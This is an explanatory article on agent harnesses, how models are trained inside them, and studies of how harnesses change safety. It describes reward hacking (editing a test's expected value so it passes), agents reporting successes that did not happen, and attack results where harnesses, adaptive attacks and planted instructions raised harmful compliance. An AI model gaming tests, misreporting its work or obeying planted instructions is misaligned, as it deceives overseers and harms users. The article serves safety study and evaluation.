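# Agent harnesses and the models trained inside them: how training the two together changes safety

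## How a harness turns a language model into an agent

A language model is a trained neural network that takes text as input and produces text as output. It runs only when it receives a request, and it produces one output per request. It cannot open a file or send an email itself; it can only write text describing such an action. An agent harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the output, and adds the results to the next input. This cycle repeats until the model gives an answer or the run reaches a limit. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent by the equation agent = model + harness, and counts all code and configuration outside the model as part of the harness.

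Programmers first wrote harnesses around finished models. By 2026, some developers were training a model inside the harness it would later work in, and some research systems were changing the two together. This matters for safety because an agent's behaviour comes partly from harness code, which people can read and edit line by line, and partly from the model's weights, billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Training the two together can shift behaviour from one to the other.

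Definitions of a harness still differ on borderline cases. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four things: a loop, tools that let the model perceive and change its surroundings, management of what the model reads, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. De Macedo writes that a system without the loop "answers once and stops" and is not an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) instead treats a single call as the limiting case of an agent, one allowed a single answer and no external action. The word also has an older meaning in software testing and machine learning, where a harness is a program that runs a system through a set of tests and records the score.

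The loop is only a few years old. ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal the user typed in, and made the idea popular well before it worked reliably. SWE-agent followed in 2024 with commands for finding and editing code that were designed for models rather than people. Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then adopted the same pattern.

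### One pass through the Codex loop

The Codex harness is open source, and OpenAI's engineers have described it in unusual detail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a request from the user's input to the final answer.

The harness begins by building the context, the list of items the model reads in one call. The list starts with a system message from OpenAI's server, the definitions of the available tools and a set of instructions written for the particular model. The harness then adds a description of the sandbox (an enclosure, enforced by the operating system, in which commands run), any standing instructions from the developer or the user, the current folder and the type of command shell, and finally the user's request. Each item the harness adds has a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

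The harness also selects what to include in the context. AI Engineer's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), the write-up of a talk by OpenAI's Dominik Kundel, reports that the Codex harness leaves some tools out until the model searches for them. The harness also limits the list of available skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs, to 2% of the context window, the most text the model can handle in one call. If the list exceeds that limit, the harness shortens the skill descriptions.

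Next the harness calls the model. The server converts the context into tokens, which are numbers that stand for fragments of text. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and the server turns them back into text. The harness then parses this text. If it finds only a message to the user, the work is over. If it finds a tool call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, for instance the shell tool and a command to print a file.

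The harness checks permission before it runs anything. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers, a sandbox mode that limits what a command can technically do and an approval policy that determines when the harness must stop and ask. Under the usual preset, Codex may read, edit and run commands in the project folder, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network. Chen (2026) explains in *Unlocking the Codex harness* that the harness sends the user a request, for example to run the project's tests, and pauses until the reply is "allow" or "deny". Bolin notes that the sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool, but tools that a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

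After a command runs, the harness appends the call and its output to the list and calls the model again with the longer list. In the January account, Codex resent the whole conversation each time, so the total data sent grew with the square of the number of rounds. By the time of Kundel's talk, the harness could keep a connection open and send only the newest result, while the server held the rest. The server saves computation by reusing its earlier work on any opening stretch of the context that has not changed, which is a strong reason for the harness never to edit what it has already sent. If the user changes the permissions halfway through, Codex leaves the old permissions text in place and appends a new one, so the context contains both and the model has to follow the later one.

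A long job will eventually fill the context window. When the context passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter record, a step called compaction, and continues from there.

The run ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool. This basic loop does not check the message against the actual state of the files, so an agent that meets an obstacle can report a success that did not happen. De Macedo gives this failure as the reason a harness needs controls of its own. Codex also has a goal mode for longer work, in which the harness keeps prompting the model with the original objective. In this mode too, the model signals when to stop, by calling a tool to report that it has reached the goal.

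Little of this is specific to OpenAI. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, documents a harness with the same cycle of building the context, calling the model, routing its output, collecting the tool's result and checking for overflow. The loop isn't specific to programming either. Earendil's *What is a Harness?* (2026), an introduction from a company that makes harnesses, describes a parent who emails an agent to ask about local primary schools. The agent searches the web, judges the results insufficient, searches again, builds a spreadsheet and emails it to the parent.

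### A bug fixed in three calls

This invented example, in the format Bolin describes, shows what passes between the harness and the model. A small program splits search results into pages. Its function `page_count(items, size)` has one line, `return items // size`, which in Python divides and rounds down. A test expects 3 pages for 25 items at 10 per page. The user types, "The page count test fails. Please fix it."

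At the first call, the model's context contains its instructions, the tool definitions, the permissions text, the folder's path and the user's sentence, but not yet the program. The model writes a line or two of reasoning that it should run the test and look at the code, then writes a tool call with the command `pytest -q; cat pages.py`. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the context, including the failed comparison `assert 2 == 3` and the text of `pages.py`.

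On the second call, the model reads all of that again, plus its earlier reasoning, its tool call and the output, so its input now includes the faulty line. The model then writes a second tool call with a command to change the line to `return (items + size - 1) // size`, which rounds up, and to rerun the test. The harness runs the command and appends the output, `1 passed`.

On the third call, the model reads the whole record, which now ends in `1 passed`, and writes that the function used to round down, that it now rounds up and that the test passes. This output contains no tool call, so the harness shows it to the user and stops. Codex's engineers refer to the three calls together as one "turn".

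The model's weights were the same in all three calls. The apparent memory and progress came from the list that the harness kept, and the file changed only when the harness ran a command.

### What the model can see and what it can do

A little notation makes the division of labour exact. Let $s_t$ be the complete state just before call number $t$. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) includes in it the history of the run, the tool interfaces, the permissions and the remaining budget; the files on the machine belong there too. One step of the loop is then

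$$c_t = H(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T_H(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The harness maps the state to a context $c_t$. Given this context, the model with weights $\theta$ draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi_\theta$, the rule by which it chooses its next output. The harness then parses, checks and executes the action and records the result. $T_H$ represents all these steps by giving the probability of each possible next state. In the page-count example, the faulty line was in the state $s_0$ but not in the context $c_0$.

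Consider first what the model can see. The state enters the policy only through $H$. If two states $s$ and $s'$ produce the same context, so that $H(s) = H(s')$, then

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H(s)) = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H(s'))$$

for every possible setting of the weights. Suppose one folder holds a scratch copy of a database and another, on a different machine, holds the live one, and suppose the harness reports only the path and the type of shell, which happen to match. The model will then act in the same way in both places, with the same probabilities, and no amount of training can make that particular action more careful in the second. Training can make the model more inclined to look before it acts, since a tool call that inspects the folder changes the next state and so the next context. But it can look only with the tools the harness provides.

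What the model can do depends on $T_H$, because an action is a piece of text and the harness determines its effect. Suppose the model, with the same weights and the same context, asks to write a file outside the project folder. Under one configuration the harness changes the file, and under another it pauses for the user's approval. Under a third, it refuses the request and records the refusal in the next context.

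The choice of $H$ alone can change results a lot. In *Codex as a platform*, Bonamy and Choi (2026) report results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the context, together with compaction, raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. Researchers have begun to treat this part of the harness as a policy in its own right. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) calls it the "context policy" and tries to improve it without changing the model.

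### Reinforcement learning, reward and visible reasoning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model attempts a task, and the attempt leaves a trajectory, which Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes as a sequence of tokens, tool calls and observations produced by one policy. A score follows, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the outputs in high-scoring trajectories become more probable and those in low-scoring ones less so. OpenAI trained codex-1, a version of its o3 model for software engineering, by this method on real coding tasks, partly so that it would run tests again and again until they passed. *WHALE* (2026), which describes a method for improving weights and harness together, states the quantity to maximise as

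$$J(\theta, h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta,h}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, \tau)],$$

where $x$ is a task, $\tau$ a trajectory, $R$ the score and $h$ the whole harness, in the notation above both $H$ and $T_H$. The average runs over trajectories that model and harness produce jointly, so the score grades the pair. An update to the weights strengthens whatever the model wrote in the contexts that this harness built, and the same habit may or may not make sense in another.

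The score is called the reward, and the program that computes it is the verifier. For coding tasks, the verifier is often a test suite. *WHALE* scales the reward to lie between 0 and 1. A verifier rewards what it measures, which may fall short of what its designers wanted. In the page-count example, the model could have changed the expected 3 in the test to a 2. The output would again have been `1 passed`, and unless the verifier kept its own copy of the test, the reward would have been the same as for a real repair. Earning reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Reinforcement learning makes reward hacking more frequent wherever it raises the score, because the weight update depends on the score and not on how the model earned it.

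Many current models write out intermediate steps before they act, as the model did above when it planned to run the test. An overseer can check this reasoning as well as the actions. An agent's monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what it is doing from its reasoning and actions together. The harness and the service behind it also affect monitorability. In Codex, as Bolin shows, the server returns each piece of reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted portion. The harness sends both back with the next call, and OpenAI's server decrypts the encrypted portion. The user therefore sees a summary, and neither the user nor the harness can read the encrypted reasoning that carries over to the next call.

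### Four degrees of coupling

$J$ depends on both $\theta$ and $h$, and developers can adjust either or both. Coupling is the degree to which they have adjusted a model's weights to suit a particular harness, or a harness to suit a particular model. The table lists four degrees of coupling.

| Arrangement | Model's weights | Harness | Contexts the model learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model in a hand-written harness | Fixed | Written by people | None from this harness |
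| Model fine-tuned on recorded trajectories | Trained to imitate | Fixed during training | Those the recorded agent reached, often a stronger one |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning through the harness (harness-native training) | Trained on reward | Fixed during training | Those its own actions led to |
| Model and harness both changed in training | Trained | Rewritten by a search or learned | Its own, in a harness that keeps changing |

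When the model is already finished, either the model or the harness can be replaced, at least in principle. Earendil says a harness normally includes a translation layer that lets the user swap one company's model for another's, and de Macedo considers harnesses in general to be independent of any specific model. In that case, anything specific to the harness is in code and instructions.

*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) starts with a weaker model and a harness already improved to suit it. Fine-tuning that model to imitate a stronger model's complete recorded trajectories can break its fit to the harness. Training it on the stronger model's corrections at the states the weaker model actually visits preserves the fit. In the notation above, imitation adjusts $\pi_\theta$ at contexts the stronger model reached, but the weaker model reaches different contexts once it makes an error.

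Reinforcement learning through the harness avoids this mismatch, since the model learns from the contexts its own actions produce. The Codex models are the best-known case, though the public evidence is thin. In *How I think about Codex*, Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua of OpenAI saying that they are "trained in the presence of the harness", with tool use, execution loops and compaction as part of what they learn. Willison calls this the first such acknowledgement he has seen from inside the company. According to the AI Engineer write-up, OpenAI trained its models from GPT-5 onward to edit files in one particular patch format, and training also made them use a certain search program so habitually that the harness installs it where it is missing. These sources don't disclose the rewards or the share of training that ran through the harness. Zhang reads the public material on Codex and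 Claude Code as mainly describing how companies deploy these agents, and finds no statement of whether either company trains its models to coordinate sub-agents, which are separate model runs that handle parts of an agent's task.

Most systems that change both the harness and the model are research projects from 2026. *Co-Harness* (2026) alternates between improving the harness with the model held fixed and training the model on the cleaner trajectories that the better harness produces. It argues that optimising both at once is impractical, because testing a harness takes full runs and because changing the model alters which harness edits are worth making. *WHALE* also alternates, in small steps, so that neither part changes much before the other adapts. *JoMoHa* (2026) argues that naive alternation does not ensure that the two stay compatible, and that *WHALE* still depends on a fixed outside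 model to propose harness changes. Its own method applies reinforcement learning to both the harness and the model.

Commercial products do not fit neatly into one row. Chua adds that the Codex harness "is shaped around how the model plans", and OpenAI, which offers that harness as a hosted service, promises in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) to keep improving it alongside its models. Training adapts the weights to the harness, and between releases engineers adapt the harness to the weights by hand, a task *WHALE* gives to a search. Codex therefore lies somewhere between harness-native training and the joint systems.

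## What the harness does to safety when the weights stay the same

Suppose a company trains a model inside its own harness, and the resulting agent then carries out more harmful requests than the original model did in plain conversation. The training may be to blame, or the harness may have had the same effect on the untrained model. Write $A(\theta,h)$ for the share of harmful requests that an agent with weights $\theta$ and harness $h$ carries out, $h_0$ for a direct call with no harness, and $\theta'$ for the weights after training. Then

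$$A(\theta',h)-A(\theta,h_0)=\underbrace{[A(\theta,h)-A(\theta,h_0)]}_{\text{harness}}+\underbrace{[A(\theta',h)-A(\theta,h)]}_{\text{training}}.$$

Researchers can measure a harness's effect on safety without training anything. Two studies from 2026 measured this effect or something close to it, and their results appear to conflict. In one, two of three harnesses changed average safety by less than a point. In the other, a harness raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 2% of requests to 72%.

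### The same questions through four kinds of call

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same test questions to six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. The ReAct harness ran the model in a loop of up to five rounds and gave it a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the question's own text. In the multi-agent harness, the model answered, a second call to the same model criticised the answer, and the model could then revise it once. The map-reduce harness split the question into parts, sent the parts to separate calls and combined the results.

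The questions came from public tests. BBQ consists of short passages about people in which a stereotype suggests an answer. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench, combined here into one test, measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. A set of sycophancy questions measures whether a model adopts an opinion because the user holds it. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, but added the sycophancy set later, after realising that the original items tested knowledge about AI rather than sycophancy. The registration also defined a change of less than 2 percentage points in either direction as no real difference. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

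Across all models and tests, 75.9% of answers to direct calls were safe, compared with 75.1% in the ReAct harness, 75.0% in the multi-agent harness and 68.6% under map-reduce. The share of safe answers fell by 0.8 points in both the ReAct and multi-agent harnesses, a drop that is detectable in a sample this large but falls inside the 2-point margin. Under map-reduce it fell by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

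The ReAct result is weaker evidence than it looks. That harness called the model again only after a tool call, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with usable logs contain one. In the other three-quarters, the harness called the model only once, which amounted to a direct call with longer instructions. Gringras concedes that this version is closer to asking a model to reason aloud than to a working ReAct agent with outside search.

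### How map-reduce changed the question

In an invented question in the style of BBQ, a passage describes a 25-year-old and a 78-year-old who both rang a help desk, and the question is which of them had forgotten a password. The options are (A) the younger caller, (B) the older caller and (C) cannot be determined. C is correct because the passage doesn't include that information.

Under map-reduce, the model first reads the whole item and writes sub-questions, perhaps "What does the passage say about each caller?" and "Which caller forgot the password?" The harness then sends each sub-question to a separate model call, or worker, without the rest of the item or its answer options. The worker given the password question isn't offered "cannot be determined" and may well name the older caller. Finally, the model receives the original item and its options, along with the workers' answers, and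 picks a letter.

Gringras logged the inputs to these steps for three of the models. Because some test questions have no answer options, options appeared in only 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step and 75 of 150 to the combining step. Workers saw them in just 8 of 423 inputs. In the earlier notation, the harness had changed $H$, and the workers' contexts no longer held the test designers' original question. On BBQ questions whose passage leaves the answer open, DeepSeek's rate of stereotyped answers rose from 2.7% under direct calls to 28.9% under map-reduce.

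A repaired version of map-reduce gave every worker the answer options and told it to consider them. On 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when called directly, 157 under the original map-reduce and 186 under the repaired version. The repair therefore recovered 29 of the 32 lost answers, or 91%. It recovered 66% of the loss for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. This suggests that the missing options account for much of the fall in most of these models, but the exact share is uncertain because the repair also added the instruction to consider them.

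Longer reasoning does not explain the fall in scores. When Gringras had five models reason at length with the whole question in view, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by 5.5 to 30.0 points on the same questions.

A further experiment tested how answer options alone affect safety scores. Five models answered 220 questions with and without options. Without them, scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open ones, so these gaps reflect both different answers and different graders. Even so, a published safety score is hard to interpret without knowing the question format.

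Models score higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA when the questions are open, yet map-reduce, whose workers answer open questions, lowers both scores. The likeliest explanation is that the workers answered fragments of the questions, and the final call then had to fit their answers to options they weren't written for. One result supports this explanation. When a similar harness sent the whole question to three workers and combined their answers, the scores barely changed, at 772 of 1,100 either way with options and 837 against 843 for open questions. But no experiment in the study isolates the effect of fragments.

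### What the averages hide

Map-reduce changed the pooled score on the sycophancy questions by only 0.4 points, but two models given the same questions in the same harness moved much further, in opposite directions. The share of cases in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The sub-questions suggest a reason. In these items, the user describes themselves before asking for the model's view. Opus included the user's politics, values or stated opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of cases when its sub-questions included such details and in 46.0% when they did not. For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Splitting the question may therefore help a model that nearly always agrees with the user, by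 keeping the user's opinion from some of the workers. Opus had less to gain, and its sub-questions included the user's details more often. Gringras treats this analysis as exploratory because the models' own sub-questions determined which items were in each group.

The multi-agent harness had similarly uneven effects. Its pooled score fell 0.8 points, but its accuracy on BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

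Gringras also divided the variation among all the answers by source. The choice of test accounts for 15.1% of it and the choice of harness for 0.5%. The harness share is this small even though one harness out of four lowered the safety rate by about seven points. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, and about 74% of answers are safe, so the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four averages reported above (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.4% of that total and close to the published share. The tests' share is large mostly because their pass rates differ widely, from 90.8% on BBQ to 33.8% on sycophancy under direct calls. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the gap between the best and worst way of calling the model was 47.5 points.

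Gringras acknowledges several limits. The tests use bias, flattery, truthfulness and over-refusal as proxies for safety, and none covers weapons, hacking or deliberate deception. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, so they are especially vulnerable to a harness that drops answer options. The harnesses are plain, without outside search or long-term memory, and each has its own internal prompts, so the results reflect the harness and its prompts together. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, was also the main tool for building the test software. Excluding its results reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points.

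### The change in attack success rate

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, measured harmful compliance itself. They ran four OpenAI models in five published harnesses for chemistry and biology, and gave each combination the same 50 harmful chemistry requests that they gave the model alone. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that produce a harmful answer, according to three automated judges built on GPT-5.5. The effect of the harness is the difference

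$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{harness}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{base}},$$

which is the harness term of the identity above. With direct requests, GPT-5.2 alone gave a harmful answer to 1 request in 50, or 2%. In the DrugAgent harness it gave one to 36, or 72%, so $\Delta\mathrm{ASR}$ is +70 points. Under an automated adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 alone again failed on 1 request in 50. In CACTUS it failed on 30, or 60%, a change of +58 points.

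The table gives the rate for each model alone and then the change, in percentage points, that each harness brought.

| | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.5, direct | GPT-5.6-Luna, direct | GPT-6-Luna, direct | GPT-5.2, adaptive | GPT-5.5, adaptive | GPT-5.6-Luna, adaptive | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 | −20 | +58 | +56 | +22 |
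| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +20 | +58 | +32 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 | +20 | +54 | +40 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | +6 | +52 | +40 | +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 | +2 | +36 | +18 | +6 |

A change of 2 points is a single request, so with direct requests STELLA barely changed the four models' rates, and GPT-6-Luna's rate was about the same in all five harnesses. But under the adaptive attack, STELLA raised GPT-5.5's rate by 52 points, and every harness raised GPT-6-Luna's.

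A model may also refuse less often in a harness even when its attack success rate stays low. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of direct requests on its own and 8.7% in DrugAgent, but its average rate of harmful answers stayed below 3% in both cases. The judges may not count an answer as harmful if it is incomplete or technically wrong, and DrugAgent seems to make models worse at science. It cut GPT-5.2's score on a set of graduate-level questions from 62% to 28%. Lee and colleagues doubt that technical errors will prevent harm for long as models improve.

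The measured effect also depends on the counting rule. For direct requests, the researchers sampled three answers and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Averaged over single answers, DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate from 1.3% to 50.0%, an increase of 48.7 points, compared with 70 under the any-of-three rule. In another condition, with reworded requests, STELLA lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's rate by 4 points when averaged over single answers but raised it by 4 under the any-of-three rule. The adaptive attack ran only once for each combination. These limitations don't cast doubt on the changes of 40 or 50 points, but the single-digit changes could easily be different in a second run.

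### Small averages and large extremes

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from which results each emphasizes. Gringras's abstract leads with pooled averages, while the chart on the second page of Lee and colleagues' paper shows the largest increase for each combination. The twenty changes under direct requests in the table average +9.5 points, but their median is +1, and the mean drops to +3.5 without DrugAgent. In both studies, a typical harness had little effect when the request was direct.

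The studies also used different kinds of prompts. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions in Gringras, about 5%, are requests a model should refuse, whereas all 50 chemistry requests are. The effects on those few unsafe prompts can be sizeable. Llama 4, for example, refused 94.4% of them when called directly and 83.2% under map-reduce. Starting rates matter too, because a model that starts at 2% can hardly get safer, so any large change has to be an increase. GPT-5.2 started at 56% under the adaptive attack, and the harnesses changed that rate by anywhere from −20 to +20 points.

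Gringras's tests did not include attacks on the models, which may be the most important difference. Under the adaptive attack, 19 of the 20 combinations in the table got worse, and the average across all 20 worsened by 29 points. The science harnesses are also complete agents with their own instructions, tools and multi-step routines, so they change far more of what the model reads than a critic or a scratchpad does.

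Averaging over models also hides differences between frameworks in studies of planted instructions, where an attacker hides commands in material that the agent reads during an ordinary task. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that attack success, pooled over 18 models, ranges from 23.4% to 26.1% across nine frameworks for building agents, a difference that is not statistically significant. Within a single model, the median gap between the best and worst framework is 10.2 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it is 36.5.

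*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps among three general-purpose harnesses. GLM-5.2 carried out planted instructions in 12.6% of runs in Nanobot, 23.8% in Hermes and 54.7% in OpenClaw. It was safer than MiniMax M3 in Nanobot but less safe in the other two, so a safety ranking of models made in one harness may not hold in another. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower range for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 40.0% to 48.6% across three harnesses. Each harness had 120 test cases or fewer, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

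### Which part of the harness is responsible

Lee and colleagues tested the STELLA and Biomni harnesses with parts switched off. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 had an attack success rate of 54% in the full STELLA harness, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. In Biomni the rate was 56% with tools and 60% without. All these rates are far above the 2% for the model alone, so neither tools nor memory can be the whole cause in these harnesses. The remaining possible causes are the instructions, the added context and the repeated calls. The researchers describe the test as exploratory because the parts depend on one another. STELLA, for example, needs its code interpreter to produce a final answer, so the version "without tools" still had the interpreter.

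Experiments that change only the wording of a harness's instructions have found large effects. In a follow-up by Gringras, a harness made the same four calls each time, and only the review instructions changed. The mildest wording moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most aggressive demand to look for bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, as models increasingly answered "cannot be determined" to questions the passage answered. An equally aggressive demand to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score.

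*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) varied only the end of the system prompt, which had a few sentences urging caution, a few urging tool use, or neither. Across six models, this changed the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models in a harness that had only a list of tools, with no memory or planning. The models made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that they had refused in chat. When a safety reminder replaced a neutral prompt, that share fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, so access to tools wasn't the only difference from chat.

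The most precise ablation is in *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat format and 3% when the input also included an agent role, instructions for using tools and the tool specifications. To find out which addition mattered, the researchers measured how well a pattern of activity inside the network separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request shows more of the pattern than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.927 in plain chat, 0.933 after adding the role, 0.891 after adding the instructions and 0.740 after adding the tool specifications. It was 0.916 for a chat input padded to about the same length, so length did not cause the drop.

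Tool specifications normally come in a structured format called a schema, full of brackets and field names. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the specifications as plain text, the separation recovered to 0.885. When they kept the schema but replaced its meaningful words with nonsense, it reached only 0.776, so the format did more damage than the content. Counteracting the format's effect inside the network raised refusals from 5% to 47.5%, although a stronger correction mostly produced gibberish. They also used the finding to build a safeguard. The model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text, and gets the schema only if it approves. This raised average refusals across four models, two of them commercial, from 23.8% to 70.6%.

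The evidence from inside the network comes from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It may not apply to the GPT models in the chemistry study, where switching off Biomni's tools did not restore GPT-5.5's safety. But where these experiments do identify a cause, it is what the model reads ($H$ in the earlier notation).

### Where fixed weights stop being a clean baseline

Pan and colleagues suggest that schemas may have this effect because training in tool use has repeatedly paired the format with taking action, so the format itself may prompt the model to act. They did not test this. If they are right, even the harness term in the identity depends on earlier training, because the same harness would affect a model differently if it had learned to use tools in another way.

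Neither main study shows what further training inside the harness would do. Gringras wrote generic harnesses for the study, Lee and colleagues took theirs from published science projects, and neither paper reports that any of the models had trained in them. Such training could teach a model to refuse in the contexts a harness produces, or it could reward finishing the task there and make refusals even rarer. The measured effect would also depend on the baseline. If a developer trained GPT-5.5 inside CACTUS and the new agent failed on 45% of requests under the adaptive attack, that would be 15 points lower than the 60% for the same model and harness without the training, but far higher than the 2% for the model alone.

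*HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that persist in an agent's stored records, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and in Anthropic's Claude Code. The model's safety score was 62.3 in Codex and 39.4 in Claude Code, where higher is safer. Familiarity could explain the gap, since OpenAI trains its Codex models with that harness present. Codex could equally be the safer harness for any model. Distinguishing these explanations would require running at least one Anthropic model in both harnesses too, but *HarnessSafe* reports results in both only for GPT-5.6-Sol.

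## How a model is trained through its harness

A model becomes familiar with a harness by working inside it during training. In harness-native training, the developer runs every practice attempt through the harness that customers will use, scores the result and adjusts the model's weights. Older reinforcement-learning software made this difficult because the training program ran the agent loop itself. To train a model for a harness such as Claude Code, a team had to write a simplified copy of the harness inside the training program, so the model learned from contexts the real harness would never build. Newer systems leave the harness unchanged and connect to it at the point where it calls the model, a step every harness includes.

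*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of such a system. The team, from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three coding harnesses (OpenHands SDK, Claude Code and OpenCode), with a separate training run for each.

### One attempt, from sandbox to reward

A training task in LEGO-RL consists of a problem statement, a ready-to-run code repository and a verifier. For each attempt, the system starts a fresh sandbox and puts the repository in it. Without changing the harness's own code, a small adapter launches the harness in the sandbox and directs its model calls to a server that the trainer controls.

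From then on the loop runs as it would for a customer. Du and colleagues treat the harness as part of the environment, so training changes the weights $\theta$ and leaves the harness's two functions, $H$ and $T_H$, alone. (HarnessAdapt-RL, the method in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), also changes the harness's tools during the run.)

When the harness stops, the verifier runs its tests on the files the agent left behind. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This reward is only informative if the agent had to solve the problem to get it, so the sandbox hides the repository's history, restricts the network and withholds the tests until grading.

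Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a sandbox that never finished setting up. Scoring those as zero would train the model away from whatever it was doing at the time. LEGO-RL therefore gives them no weight in the update, which removed 2.4% of attempts in OpenHands, 6.4% in OpenCode and 7.1% in Claude Code. An attempt that reaches its turn or token limit keeps its score, because the model could have worked faster.

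An attempt in OpenHands took about 15 minutes on average, and the agent's own work accounted for 91% of that time. A full run makes three passes through 2,699 tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass. That comes to nearly 65,000 attempts, or almost two years of agent time if they ran one after another. LEGO-RL runs many attempts at once and updates the weights without waiting for the slowest to finish. Some attempts therefore come from outdated weights, but LEGO-RL limits the lag to one version.

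### What the recording contains and what it misses

The harness and trainer are linked by a proxy, a program that passes messages between the harness and the model. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design from the chip company Nvidia. The proxy first identifies which company's request format the harness uses. It then translates the request into a common format and adds an instruction to return the probability of each token. Next, it forwards the request to the model in training and stores the input tokens, the output tokens and their probabilities. Finally, it converts the reply to the format the harness expects. The proxy needs only the harness's model calls, so the harness can be a closed program whose code is unavailable to the trainer.

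The recording of an attempt is thus a list of pairs, $(c_1,a_1),(c_2,a_2),\dots$, each a context and the model's response to it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a training system from Microsoft, explain what this list misses. In earlier agent training there was one growing history. Each context was the previous one plus the last action and its result, so the only thing hidden from the model was the environment. A full harness also has a state of its own, which can include stored notes, running sub-agents and older material it has cut from the history. He and colleagues write the complete state as

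$$s_t = (s_t^{\text{harness}},\, s_t^{\text{env}}),$$

and the model sees only the context that the harness derives from it. The technical name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process: the outcome depends on the whole state, but whoever chooses the action sees only part of it.

Harness state that the model never sees can still shape its weights. Suppose a harness ends every run after 100 calls, and the limit never appears in the model's context. Attempts that reach the limit fail, so training favours finishing quickly, and the model keeps this habit even if engineers later remove the limit. A model trained this way can depend on facts about its harness that nobody wrote into its instructions and that it could not state if asked.

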